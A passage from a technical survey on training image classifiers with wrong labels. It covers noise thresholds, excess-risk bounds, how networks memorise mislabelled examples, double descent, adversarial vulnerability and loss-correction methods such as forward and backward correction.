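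With more than two classes, the threshold also depends on how many wrong classes share the errors. If the errors from one class are spread evenly over s others, a clear image from that class gets the right label with probability 1 − e and each of those wrong labels with probability e/s. The best classifier's answer for that image therefore stays the same while e is below s/(s + 1). Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, call this value the tipping point. It is one half for pair noise, two thirds when two wrong classes share the errors, and (K − 1)/K when all of them do. For an ambiguous image, the best answer can change at a much lower error rate, as the 20% example shows.

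Rolnick and colleagues tested uneven errors on MNIST with 20 random labels for each correct one, making one wrong class increasingly likely. Accuracy stayed close to its level under symmetric noise until that wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. The results changed little when the favoured wrong class was one that networks often confuse with the right one. However, handwritten digits are a mild test because few are ambiguous enough for a shifted boundary to matter.

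### Errors concentrated on some images

A noise rate of 5% is far below all these thresholds. But if all the errors fall on 8% of the images, 62.5% of the labels there are wrong. With two classes, the classifier that best predicts the noisy labels is wrong on that whole 8%. With ten classes, if the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each wrong class has 6.9% of the labels and the right one still leads with 37.5%. If the errors all go to the same wrong class, that class has 62.5% of the labels and the classifier predicts it instead.

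Whatever the pattern of errors, if a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the best predictor of the recorded labels has a true error rate at most 2e above that of the Bayes classifier. At 5% noise, the limit is 10 percentage points. The bound holds because any classifier's error rate against the recorded labels is within e of its true error rate, and the best predictor matches the recorded labels at least as well as the Bayes classifier does.

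No method can avoid such losses in general. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves that when label errors can depend on both the image and its class, every method's worst-case risk is at least a constant times the noise level. Ordinary empirical risk minimisation already matches that dependence, so other methods need extra information or assumptions to do better.

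Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, worked out which assumptions suffice for two classes. Let t be the probability that a given image is a cat, and let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the chances that its label is wrong if it is a cat or a dog. All three may vary from image to image. Leaving aside images that are exact ties, the theorem has two conditions:

- The two error rates sum to at most 2ρ\*, for some ρ\* below one half.
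- The ratio (ρ₁ − ρ₀) / [(2t − 1)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)] is at most a\*, for some a\* below 1.

The result concerns excess risk, which is a classifier's error rate minus the lowest achievable one. For any classifier,

excess risk on true labels ≤ (excess risk on noisy labels) / [(1 − 2ρ\*)(1 − a\*)]

The ratio in the second condition compares the imbalance between the error rates with the clarity of the image. With error rates of 0.2 for cats and 0 for dogs, the ratio is 2.5 for an image that is 55% cat, so the condition fails. For an image that is 70% cat, the ratio is 0.625, so the condition holds. The ratio equals 1 at 62.5% cat, which is where the answer changed in the example above.

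If the two rates are equal at every image, the ratio is zero and the best classifier stays the same. This holds even if errors depend heavily on the image, with 45% of blurred pictures mislabelled and 1% of sharp ones. The assumption that errors are independent of the image is therefore stricter than necessary. It is enough that cats and dogs that look alike get wrong labels equally often, and less than half the time.

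When the rate is a constant ρ for all images, the bound becomes an equality with a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ). For the face classifier with 37.5% of its labels flipped, that factor is 4. A classifier with a true error rate of 11% would disagree with 40.25% of those noisy labels, and one with a true error rate of 4% would disagree with 38.5%. A seven-point difference in accuracy would therefore appear as a difference of only 1.75 points when measured against the noisy labels.

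Recent theory still requires labels to be informative for every image. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates to sum to less than 1 for each image, since labels that agree with the truth only on average could be useless for some images. Plain training needs a stronger condition. Error rates of 0.2 and 0 meet the paper's requirement, but the image that is 55% cat is still classified as a "dog".

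The effect of label errors also depends on which images they fall on. Oyen and colleagues generated points in a plane from up to ten partly overlapping classes, so that they knew the exact class probabilities, and trained a small network on 100 points per class. The most harmful errors were those placed farthest from the true class boundaries, deep inside the classes, where they created false boundaries. These errors reduced accuracy significantly at noise rates of just 10% and 20%, although Oyen and colleagues warn in their abstract of noise that "targets decision boundaries". Errors near the boundaries probably do less harm because choosing the less likely class for a borderline image lowers accuracy only slightly. Answering "dog" for images that are 55% likely to be cats and 45% likely to be dogs lowers accuracy on them by 10 points, compared with 98 points for images that are 99% likely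 to be cats.

The effect was weaker on photographs. Their true class probabilities are unknown, so Oyen and colleagues used visual similarity as a substitute. They compared errors that depended on the image with errors that depended only on class, sending each class's errors to one other class. At 20% noise, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 reached 76.9% accuracy with image-dependent errors and 78.2% with class-dependent ones. On CIFAR-100, at the same noise level, the figures were 53.8% and 57.4%. At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, the image-dependent errors did slightly less harm.

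The same tests also count against the theory because, with class-dependent errors on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 78.2% at 20% noise to 58.9% at 40%, although both rates are below the threshold of one half. Wei and colleagues' comparison of human and simulated labels for CIFAR-10 provides stronger evidence that it matters where the errors fall.

Label errors do the least harm on images unlike any in the test set. When Rolnick and colleagues gave random CIFAR-10 labels to CIFAR-100 images, accuracy fell about half as much as when they gave random labels to CIFAR-10 images. Random labels on images of pure static had no visible effect. This fits the earlier finding that wrong images from web searches do less damage than symmetric noise.

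### Limited data

Even where noise leaves the most common label unchanged, it makes that label harder to identify. With two classes and 30% symmetric noise, an image with a 55% chance of being a cat is labeled "cat" 52% of the time, so the lead over "dog" shrinks from 10 points to 4. In general, symmetric noise at rate ρ multiplies the lead by 1 − 2ρ. Because chance variation in each label's share falls with the square root of the number of labels, detecting the smaller lead takes 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels, or 6.25 times as many at 30% noise and 100 times at 45%.

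Cannings and colleagues derive the same factor for the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among the k training images most similar to the new one. For large training sets, symmetric noise multiplies the part of the excess risk due to chance by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², but does not change the part due to neighbours that differ from the new image. Using more neighbours offsets some of this increase. With 12 features and 30% noise, their formulas imply that the best number of neighbours is about four times the number for clean labels, and the excess risk is then about 1.6 times its value with clean labels.

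Wrong labels can make the majority class easier to identify. Suppose 55% of a set of images show cats and the rest show dogs, and annotators label half the dogs "cat" but never mislabel a cat. Then 22.5% of the labels are wrong, but the share of "cat" labels rises from 55% to 77.5%. Cannings and colleagues prove that label errors favouring the more likely class near the decision boundary can reduce the excess risk of the nearest-neighbour classifier.

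In MNIST experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. The total number of labels therefore rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. This is close to the 21.5 expected from the voting arithmetic, in which the number of labels needed grows as the inverse square of the slope of the line relating tₖ and qₖ. That slope fell from 1/11 to 1/51. Larger batches also helped, which Rolnick and colleagues attribute to the gradients from random labels roughly cancelling when averaged.

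*Transitions, Losses, and Re-parameterizations* (2018) gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk of any method that learns two classes from a finite number of noisy labels. In this bound, noise multiplies the number of training examples by a coefficient that depends on the transition matrix. The bound still falls with more data at the same rate as it would with clean labels, but as if the dataset were smaller.

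For neural networks, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels*, derive an upper bound on excess risk. With independent images, it is proportional to the sum of two terms:

B√(D + 2 + log d)/√n + B^(−τ/(d + 1))

Here n is the number of images, D the number of hidden layers, d the number of input values per image, B a limit on the size of the weights, and τ a measure of how smooth the true classifier is. The first term covers the error from limited data, and the second covers the error from restricting the network.

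The bound does not include the noise rate, but this doesn't show that noise is harmless, because the theorem does not cover a network trained on noisy labels and judged on correct ones. It covers only networks trained and judged on the same kind of labels, either noisy or correct. The bound is also very loose for images. A CIFAR image has 3,072 input values, so with τ = 1, halving the second term would require multiplying B by 2 to the power 3,073. Liu and colleagues refine the result for data that lie on a surface of much lower dimension.

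With limited data, a little symmetric noise can also act as regularisation, a penalty that stops a classifier from becoming too confident. Lee and Barber (2022), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, start from the fact that flipping each of two labels with probability ρ is equivalent to replacing a fraction 2ρ of them with coin tosses. On average, the training loss then becomes

(1 − 2ρ)(L + λR), with λ = 2ρ/(1 − 2ρ)

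where L is the loss on the original labels and R the loss on pure coin tosses. For the linear classifiers they study, R grows with the size of the weights, so the noise keeps the weights small.

With d features and n images, the bound on the excess loss is, up to a constant, √ρ + √(d log n / n)/√ρ, which is smallest when ρ is about √(d log n / n). For ten features and a million images, this means corrupting roughly 1% of the labels, ignoring the unknown constants. The bound applies to the loss, not to accuracy. An ordinary penalty on the weights would serve the same purpose without corrupting any labels.

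### Learners that miss the best predictor

Some classifiers trained on noisy labels do not approach the lowest achievable error rate, even with more data. Linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method, models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points and draws a straight boundary between the clouds. Cannings and colleagues simulated two such clouds, with 90% of the points in one class and 10% in the other, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. The lowest achievable error rate was 7.0%. The nearest-neighbour classifier and the support vector machine, which looks for a boundary with a wide margin, came close to that rate as the training set grew. Linear discriminant analysis did not, even though the best boundary was a straight line.

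The flips had raised the smaller class's apparent share from 10% to 34% and mixed the two classes' points together. The method did not correct for either change, so its boundary had the right direction but the wrong position. If the classes had been the same size, the position would also have been right.

Large neural networks can also miss the best predictor by memorising individual wrong labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a two-layer network trained on simplified data memorises them late in training, after fitting the correctly labelled examples.

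## How networks memorise wrong labels

If some cat photographs in the training set are labelled "truck", a network that memorises those labels classifies them as trucks, and may do the same with new photographs that resemble them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how far memorisation can go by training networks on random labels.

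### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a random class and trained several networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. Two were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks (they scan an image for local patterns). The others were multilayer perceptrons, simpler networks that treat the pixels as one long list. With no measures against overfitting, the results were:

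| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

Test accuracy after training on random labels was necessarily at chance level. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels and had a test accuracy of 0.11%. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones. The networks also fitted random labels on images of random noise, and began to fit them sooner than they did with photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because random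 images are easier to tell apart than photographs of the same class.

They also proved that a network with two layers and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different images of d pixel values each. The network uses d weights to project the images onto a line, where each image has its own position. It places n thresholds along the line, one just before each image, and each threshold switches on a unit for all the images beyond it. The first image activates one unit, the second image two, and so on. The last n weights can therefore be set in order, each correcting the output for one image without changing the outputs for earlier images. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 103,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

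For noise between none and total, Zhang and colleagues redrew a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks still fitted every training label, while test error rose steadily towards the 90% of random guessing. They show this only as a graph, but Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, quote figures for ordinary training of a ResNet-34, a deeper convolutional network, under symmetric noise:

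| Nominal noise rate | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87.0% | 58.7% |
| 40% | 81.9% | 48.2% |
| 60% | 74.1% | 37.4% |
| 80% | 53.8% | 18.1% |

All these rates are below the thresholds at which the best classifier changes, so the losses come from limited data and from memorisation.

Regularisation improved accuracy on true labels but did little to prevent memorisation. Zhang and colleagues tried weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random parts of a layer at each step) and data augmentation (random crops and colour changes). On ImageNet with true labels, accuracy was 77.8% with all three, 73.0% with augmentation alone and 59.8% with none. With dropout and weight decay together, the network still fitted 91.2% of random labels. The small AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels when weight decay was on.

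An older explanation for good test accuracy was limited capacity. If a family of models is too simple to fit arbitrary labels, a member that fits the training labels has probably found a real pattern. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best model in the family matches random labels on average. For these networks it is close to its maximum, so the limits on test error derived from it are useless. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if the networks were effectively simple, training and test error would be close for any labels, so random labels would produce high training error. In fact, random labels produced almost no training error. Capacity alone therefore can't explain why the same network, with the same settings and images, classifies well after training on true labels but only at chance after training on random ones.

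Training accuracy ended near 100% in both cases, but networks may still treat right and wrong labels differently. Final accuracy doesn't measure the order in which a network fits the labels when a dataset contains both.

### Shared patterns first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues studied the order in which networks learn examples. They trained a perceptron for a single pass through the data, 100 times from different starting weights, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. A network that memorised every image separately should misclassify them all about equally often. With real data, the perceptron got some images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, but with random data the differences were much smaller. They then corrupted between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Validation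 accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the network fit the corrupted labels.

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random and tracked its predictions for the mislabelled images. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of these images, but it later predicted their wrong labels.

The gradient p − y explains both phases. Suppose the feature vector of each cat image is the sum of a part s, shared by all cats, and a part uᵢ, unique to image i, and that all of these parts are orthogonal. The product h·h′, which sets how far a step on one image moves the scores of another, is then |s|² for two different cats and |s|² + |uᵢ|² for an image with itself. If 500 of 5,000 cats are labelled "truck" and the rest "cat", all 5,000 images contribute to the change in the weights along s in each pass through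 the data, but only image i contributes to the change along uᵢ. The weights therefore change much faster along s, and they change in the direction that favours the majority label, "cat". The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) gives the same explanation for the early phase.

The shared part stops changing when the average prediction matches the label frequencies, which are (0.9, 0, 0.1) for cat, dog and truck. The gradient is then (−0.1, 0, 0.1) for a correctly labelled cat and (0.9, 0, −0.9) for a mislabelled one. In the shared part, the gradients from nine correctly labelled cats cancel the gradient from one mislabelled cat, but no such cancellation happens in the individual parts, uᵢ. Further training therefore changes each uᵢ to move that image's prediction towards its own label. Predictions for mislabelled images move fastest because their gradients are nine times as long.

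Liu and colleagues prove that both phases occur in a simple linear classifier. The training data form two bell-shaped clouds, and a share Δ of the labels is reassigned by coin toss, so about Δ/2 of them are wrong. The theorem requires tight clouds and a ratio of input values to training examples between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. In the limit as both numbers grow, gradient descent first becomes more accurate on the mislabelled examples, then eventually fits every wrong label. The required ratio ensures enough separate directions for each example's individual part. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input values for 50,000 images, a ratio of 0.06, so the theorem does not cover even a linear classifier on its pixels. The evidence that deep networks behave the same way is experimental.

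Networks can also fit wrong labels before they learn the general pattern. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on arithmetic problems, some with wrong answers, and found that they fitted the wrong answers faster than the right ones. Training accuracy reached 100% quickly, but test accuracy improved only much later, probably because a rule of arithmetic is harder to learn than the visual features that cats share. The finding that networks learn patterns before wrong labels therefore applies to image classification and similar tasks, where the shared pattern is easy to learn.

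### When to stop training

Test accuracy rises while a network learns the shared patterns, then falls as it fits individual wrong labels. Early stopping ends training near the peak, which avoids much of this later fitting. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a related result, that a network has to move its weights far from their starting values to fit noisy labels. Early stopping helps less with the original labels. Zhang and colleagues found that stopping at the best moment would have raised unregularised ImageNet accuracy from 59.8% to 63.2%, and saw no benefit on CIFAR-10.

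Finding the peak requires a validation set, which usually has wrong labels too. Symmetric noise in those labels only shrinks the differences in accuracy, so a large validation set still shows where the peak is. However, *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing* (2021) found on CIFAR-10 that when both sets had noisy labels, the measured error could fall, rise and fall again during training. When only the training labels were noisy, the error could level off early. In either case, stopping as soon as the error stops falling may end training too soon.

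Dropout can also delay memorisation. Arpit and colleagues trained networks with several regularisers, each at many strengths, on random labels and on real ones. Dropout did most to lower training accuracy on random labels without lowering validation accuracy on real data, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds slightly altered images designed to fool the network. This result is compatible with that of Zhang and colleagues, although Arpit and colleagues present it as a challenge, because Zhang and colleagues asked whether networks need regularisation to generalise, not whether it slows memorisation.

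### Label noise and double descent

A smaller network can memorise fewer wrong labels, but shrinking a network does not always reduce its test error. As networks grow, test error often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just fit all its training labels. According to *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025), the pattern is strong when training labels are noisy, and more noise makes the peak higher.

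*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) tested two-layer networks on 4,000 MNIST images and five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with 0%, 10% and 20% added label noise. On CIFAR-10, the peak in test error rose with the noise rate and moved towards larger networks, because wrong labels are harder to fit and a network must be larger to fit the whole training set. Networks well below that size largely avoid memorising wrong labels. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), small networks fitted mainly the correctly labelled images and matched almost none of the wrong labels.

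The usual explanation splits the error into two parts. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of many networks trained on different samples, and variance is how much the individual networks differ from that average. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) found that as networks grow, bias falls steadily while variance rises and then falls. Without added label noise, variance usually rose too little to outweigh the fall in bias, so total error went down. Label noise increased the variance enough to produce a peak in total error. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* also found a peak on the standard CIFAR-100 labels, so one can occur without added noise.

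Beyond the peak, networks fit the wrong labels but classify new images better. Arpit and colleagues had noticed something similar on MNIST, where the best network size was larger when the data included noisy examples. They suggested that extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without disrupting what it learns from real data. However, the largest networks in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* predicted the wrong label confidently and smoothly around each mislabelled image, so new images close to it are likely to get that label too. Large networks can also lose a great deal of accuracy to noise, as the ResNet-34 figures above show.

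### Is memorisation a fault?

If all memorised labels were wrong, memorisation would be a plain defect. Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a classifier also has to memorise some correct labels to be as accurate as possible. He measures memorisation by leaving an example out. For example i in a training set S, the score is

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when trained on S without i]

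where h is the trained classifier and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. The score is close to 1 if the classifier gives the recorded label only when that example is in the training set.

The argument starts from the long tail of rare kinds of image in most classes, such as cats of an unusual breed or seen from an unusual angle. Suppose that 10% of all images belong to 5,000 rare kinds, each making up one image in 50,000. In a training set of 50,000 images, about 1,840 of these kinds will appear exactly once, and together those kinds account for 3.7% of new images. For each of them, the single training label is the only direct evidence of the right class, so a learner that doesn't rely on single examples could lose up to 3.7 percentage points of accuracy. There is still reason to memorise under moderate noise, because with 20% of labels wrong at random, the label of a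 lone example is right 80% of the time.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, who also led the random-label experiments, tested the idea in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Retraining a network without each image in turn would take far too long, so they trained many networks on random subsets of the images and compared those trained on a given image with those that were not. The same comparison shows which test images each training image helps the network to classify. As expected, the networks had memorised outliers and mislabelled images, but they had also memorised images that clearly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. They note that limiting model size or training time, as early stopping does, is likely to reduce memorisation, and that under-represented groups of images would lose the most accuracy.

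*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that memorised rare features can help a model handle new combinations of them. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that memorising errors may lower accuracy when the noise rate is high, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. Feldman and Zhang describe memorisation as suited to data that are long-tailed and "mostly noiseless". Whether memorisation helps overall therefore depends on how many unusual examples are rare but correctly labelled, and how many are mislabelled.

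A network can't easily tell mislabelled images from useful rare ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, points out that training on either kind of image has a large effect on the network's prediction for that same image. Only the useful rare images also improve predictions for other images, and checking this requires correctly labelled test images of the same rare kind, which are scarce. Any rule that treats hard examples as suspect, including training methods that select low-loss examples, will therefore discard some of the labels that Feldman argues a classifier needs.

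In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) labelled each CIFAR-10H image with the answer of one randomly chosen annotator, which made 5.2% of the labels wrong in the sample they checked. The wrong labels were concentrated on hard images, with 62% falling on images where fewer than 90% of annotators had chosen the true class, compared with 10% of the right labels. But right labels were so much more numerous overall that dropping every label on those hard images would discard about three right labels for each wrong one.

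### Vulnerability to small image changes

Memorising wrong labels can also make a network vulnerable to small changes in an image, even when its accuracy on unaltered images is good. The network gives the wrong answer in at least a small region around every mislabelled training image it has fitted. Few test images fall inside these regions by chance, but an adversary who can alter an image slightly may be able to push it into one. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on data with growing shares of wrong labels. Error on slightly altered images rose sharply with the noise rate, while error on unaltered images grew much more slowly. Early stopping reduced the vulnerability by avoiding memorisation.

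Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, turned this into a theorem. The adversarial risk of a classifier is the probability that a random image has some point within a distance ρ that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. Take a region of image space that contains a share μ of all images, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If label errors strike at random with probability η, and the classifier fits all m training labels exactly, then with probability at least 1 − δ

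adversarial risk ≥ μ/4, provided that m ≥ (8N / μη) log(2N/δ)

With that many training images, a mislabelled one is likely to land in each ball that holds a reasonable share of the data. Two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart, so an adversary can move any image in that ball onto the mislabelled one. The proof is for two classes and makes no assumption about the type of network or how it was trained.

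The condition on m limits the theorem in practice. N grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and Paleka and Sanyal estimate that for MNIST, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the theorem would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ training images. The effect appeared in the experiments with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal show that no general proof can close this gap by constructing data on which a classifier can fit exponentially many noisy labels and remain robust. They conclude that the explanation must involve the kinds of function that real networks tend to learn. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that the harm follows from one such tendency. Among linear models that have more weights than examples and fit noisy data exactly, the one with the smallest weights can predict well on ordinary inputs and still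 be vulnerable to altered ones.

Paleka and Sanyal found that human label errors cause less adversarial vulnerability than uniform noise at the same rate. They also prove that random flips can do nearly as much of this damage as wrong labels placed by an adversary, if the training set with random flips is somewhat larger and the allowed image change is twice as large. Zhang and colleagues saw test error rise steadily with the noise in their random-label experiments, so Paleka and Sanyal are too generous in describing those experiments as showing that networks memorise noise without increased test error.

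### Memorisation in fine-tuned models

The random-label experiments used networks trained from scratch, but pretrained networks can also memorise wrong labels, even though they start with good features. In a preliminary paper, Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of two small networks pretrained on ImageNet: ViT-S, a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches), and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network. After 40 passes through the data with ordinary cross-entropy, both networks predicted 99% to 100% of the wrong human labels in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.

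| Training labels | ViT-S clean accuracy after 40 passes | After retraining without suspected errors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 72.1% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric noise | 48.1% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100N, fine | 68.9% | 75.7% |

Wrong labels caused most of the accuracy loss in the noisier CIFAR-10 sets, because removing as many images at random changed accuracy by less than two points (last column). At 60% symmetric noise, accuracy was 48.1%, not far above the 40% that a classifier would score by copying the label of a single training image of the right class. The ResNet-34 trained from scratch scored much higher, at 74.1%, but the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

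Pretraining did make the early phase very effective. In the sample that Li and colleagues checked, 39.4% of the "worst" labels were wrong. After two passes through these labels, the predictions of ViT-S disagreed with 39.5% of them, about the share expected if it predicted the true classes. After 40 passes, they disagreed with 0.6%. Memorisation also depended on ordinary training settings. Raising the batch size from 64 to 256 images, with the same step size and number of passes, reduced the share of wrong labels fitted from 99.6% to 91.6%.

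Training fewer weights gives more protection against label noise. In *LiLAW* (2025), the accuracy of a linear probe on CIFAR-100 fell by only four or five points, from about 81%, when the symmetric noise rate rose from zero to 40%. A linear probe trains only the final layer, which has little capacity to memorise individual images.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies between a linear probe and full fine-tuning. It freezes each pretrained d × k weight matrix and trains only two thin matrices, d × r and r × k, whose product is added to it. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) proves that such an update can't fit every possible labelling once the number of examples exceeds a constant times r(d + k − r). For a 768 × 768 matrix and r = 8, that expression is 12,224, while the full matrix has 589,824 weights. But the constant is unknown, networks usually have many adapted matrices, and a network that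 can't fit every possible labelling may still fit most of the wrong labels in a particular dataset.

Experiments on language models have given similar results. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reviews a 2024 study in which LoRA and similar methods generally withstood 20% to 60% label noise better than full fine-tuning. It also describes earlier work on BERT, a language model, that found a settling phase between learning the task and memorising the noise, which would leave some time to stop training. For images, the detailed measurements by Li and colleagues come from small models, so they don't show whether much larger pretrained networks would memorise fewer wrong labels when all their weights are trained.

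## Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Early stopping leaves the labels and the loss function unchanged and ends training before the network fits the wrong labels. Other methods change how each label affects the weights, so that training can continue. Loss correction uses the transition matrix to work out what a recorded label implies about the true class. Robust losses limit the influence of labels to which the network gives a low probability. Selection and relabelling use the network's predictions to decide which labels to keep. Each approach assumes something about the errors that is often untrue of real datasets.

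### Loss correction

Suppose annotators of a two-class dataset label 20% of class-1 images as class 2, and 30% of class-2 images as class 1. The transition matrix T then has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) showed two ways to use such a matrix during training.

Forward correction applies the noise to the network's prediction before computing the loss. If pᵢ is the network's probability for true class i, the probability that the recorded label is j is

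qⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢTᵢⱼ

A prediction p = (0.9, 0.1) becomes q = (0.75, 0.25), since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Here 0.8 and 0.3 are the matrix's probabilities that class-1 and class-2 images, respectively, are labeled class 1. The cross-entropy loss uses q instead of p. For a class-2 label, the loss falls from −log 0.1 = 2.30 to −log 0.25 = 1.39, because a class-2 label is a fairly common mistake on a class-1 image. After training, the classifier outputs p without using the matrix.

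The gradient is also smaller. With respect to the score of class k, it is pₖ − pₖTₖᵧ/q_y, where y is the recorded label. By Bayes' rule, the subtracted term is the probability that the true class is k, given the recorded label and the network's current prediction. In the example, this probability is 0.72 for class 1 and 0.28 for class 2, so the gradient is (0.18, −0.18), a fifth of the uncorrected (0.9, −0.9).

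With enough data, forward correction recovers the true class probabilities as well as their ranking. Average cross-entropy is lowest when q matches the frequencies of the recorded labels, and if T has an inverse, only the true probabilities produce those frequencies. The earlier image has a 55% chance of being a cat, but annotators label it "cat" only 44% of the time because they mislabel 20% of cats and no dogs. A model trained the ordinary way predicts "dog". A model trained with forward correction learns the p that satisfies 0.8p = 0.44, which is 0.55, and predicts "cat".

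Backward correction changes the loss rather than the prediction. It multiplies the vector of losses for all possible labels by the inverse of T, which here has rows (1.4, −0.4) and (−0.6, 1.6). For the prediction (0.9, 0.1), the ordinary losses are 0.11 for a class-1 label and 2.30 for a class-2 label, and the corrected losses are −0.77 and 3.62. A class-1 image is labeled correctly 80% of the time and as class 2 the other 20%, so its average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.77) + 0.2 × 3.62 = 0.11, which equals the ordinary loss for the correct label. This equality holds for every prediction, whereas the guarantee for forward correction covers only the best predictor.

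Despite the weaker guarantee, forward correction did better in the experiments by Patrini and colleagues, probably in part because the inverse matrix magnifies differences between labels, which makes the average over a small batch vary more. If two classes exchange 45% of their labels, the inverse contains 5.5 and −4.5. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which amounts to assuming less noise. Corrected losses can also be negative, and the loss on a memorised image can fall towards minus infinity as the network becomes more confident.

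Forward correction doesn't prevent memorisation either, because fitting a wrong label still lowers the loss. Suppose the two classes are equally common and every image clearly belongs to one of them. A network that predicts all the true classes has an average corrected loss of 0.56, but one that fits every recorded label has a loss of 0.28. When labels are noisy, there is a minimum loss that a classifier can reach without memorising, so *Label Noise* (2023) puts a lower bound on the loss during training.

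### Estimating the matrix

The transition matrix is rarely known in advance. Patrini and colleagues estimate it from "perfect examples", images that certainly belong to one class:

1. They train an ordinary network on the noisy labels, so that its outputs estimate the probability of each recorded label.
2. For each class i, they look for an image that almost certainly belongs to it, such as the one to which the network gives the highest probability of label i.
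3. They use the network's probabilities for that image as row i of the matrix.
4. They train a second network with the corrected loss.

If an image certainly belongs to class i, the probability that its label is j is Tᵢⱼ by definition, so T can be estimated without any correct labels. But the first network has to estimate label probabilities accurately. A network that has memorised its training labels gives each one a probability near 1, so the estimated matrix is close to the identity matrix and the correction has almost no effect. Patrini and colleagues describe the estimate as the bottleneck of their method, and it failed on CIFAR-100, where the matrix has 10,000 entries and each class has only 500 training images.

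Later methods do not need perfect examples. T-Revision learns an adjustment to an approximate matrix during training. VolMinNet learns the matrix and the network together. A matrix that represents no label errors can always fit the data if the network learns to predict the noisy labels. VolMinNet therefore penalises the matrix's volume, which favours matrices with higher label error rates among those that fit the data.

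A single matrix can't describe noise that depends on the image, even if its averages are right. Suppose that 20% of class-1 images have wrong labels overall, but the rate is 48% for the blurred third of them and 6% for the rest. A blurred class-1 image is labelled class 1 52% of the time, so ordinary training can still get it right. Forward correction with the matrix above fits p, the predicted probability of class 1, by solving 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.52. This gives p = 0.44, so the model wrongly predicts class 2. Estimating the matrix from perfect examples adds another error. Those images are usually clear, so the class-1 row would come out as (0.94, 0.06) instead of (0.8, 0.2). A separate matrix for each image would solve the problem, but it can't be estimated from one label per image without further assumptions.

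### Robust losses

A robust loss needs no matrix. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a loss L tolerates symmetric noise if its sum over all K possible labels is the same constant C for every prediction:

Σₖ L(p, k) = C

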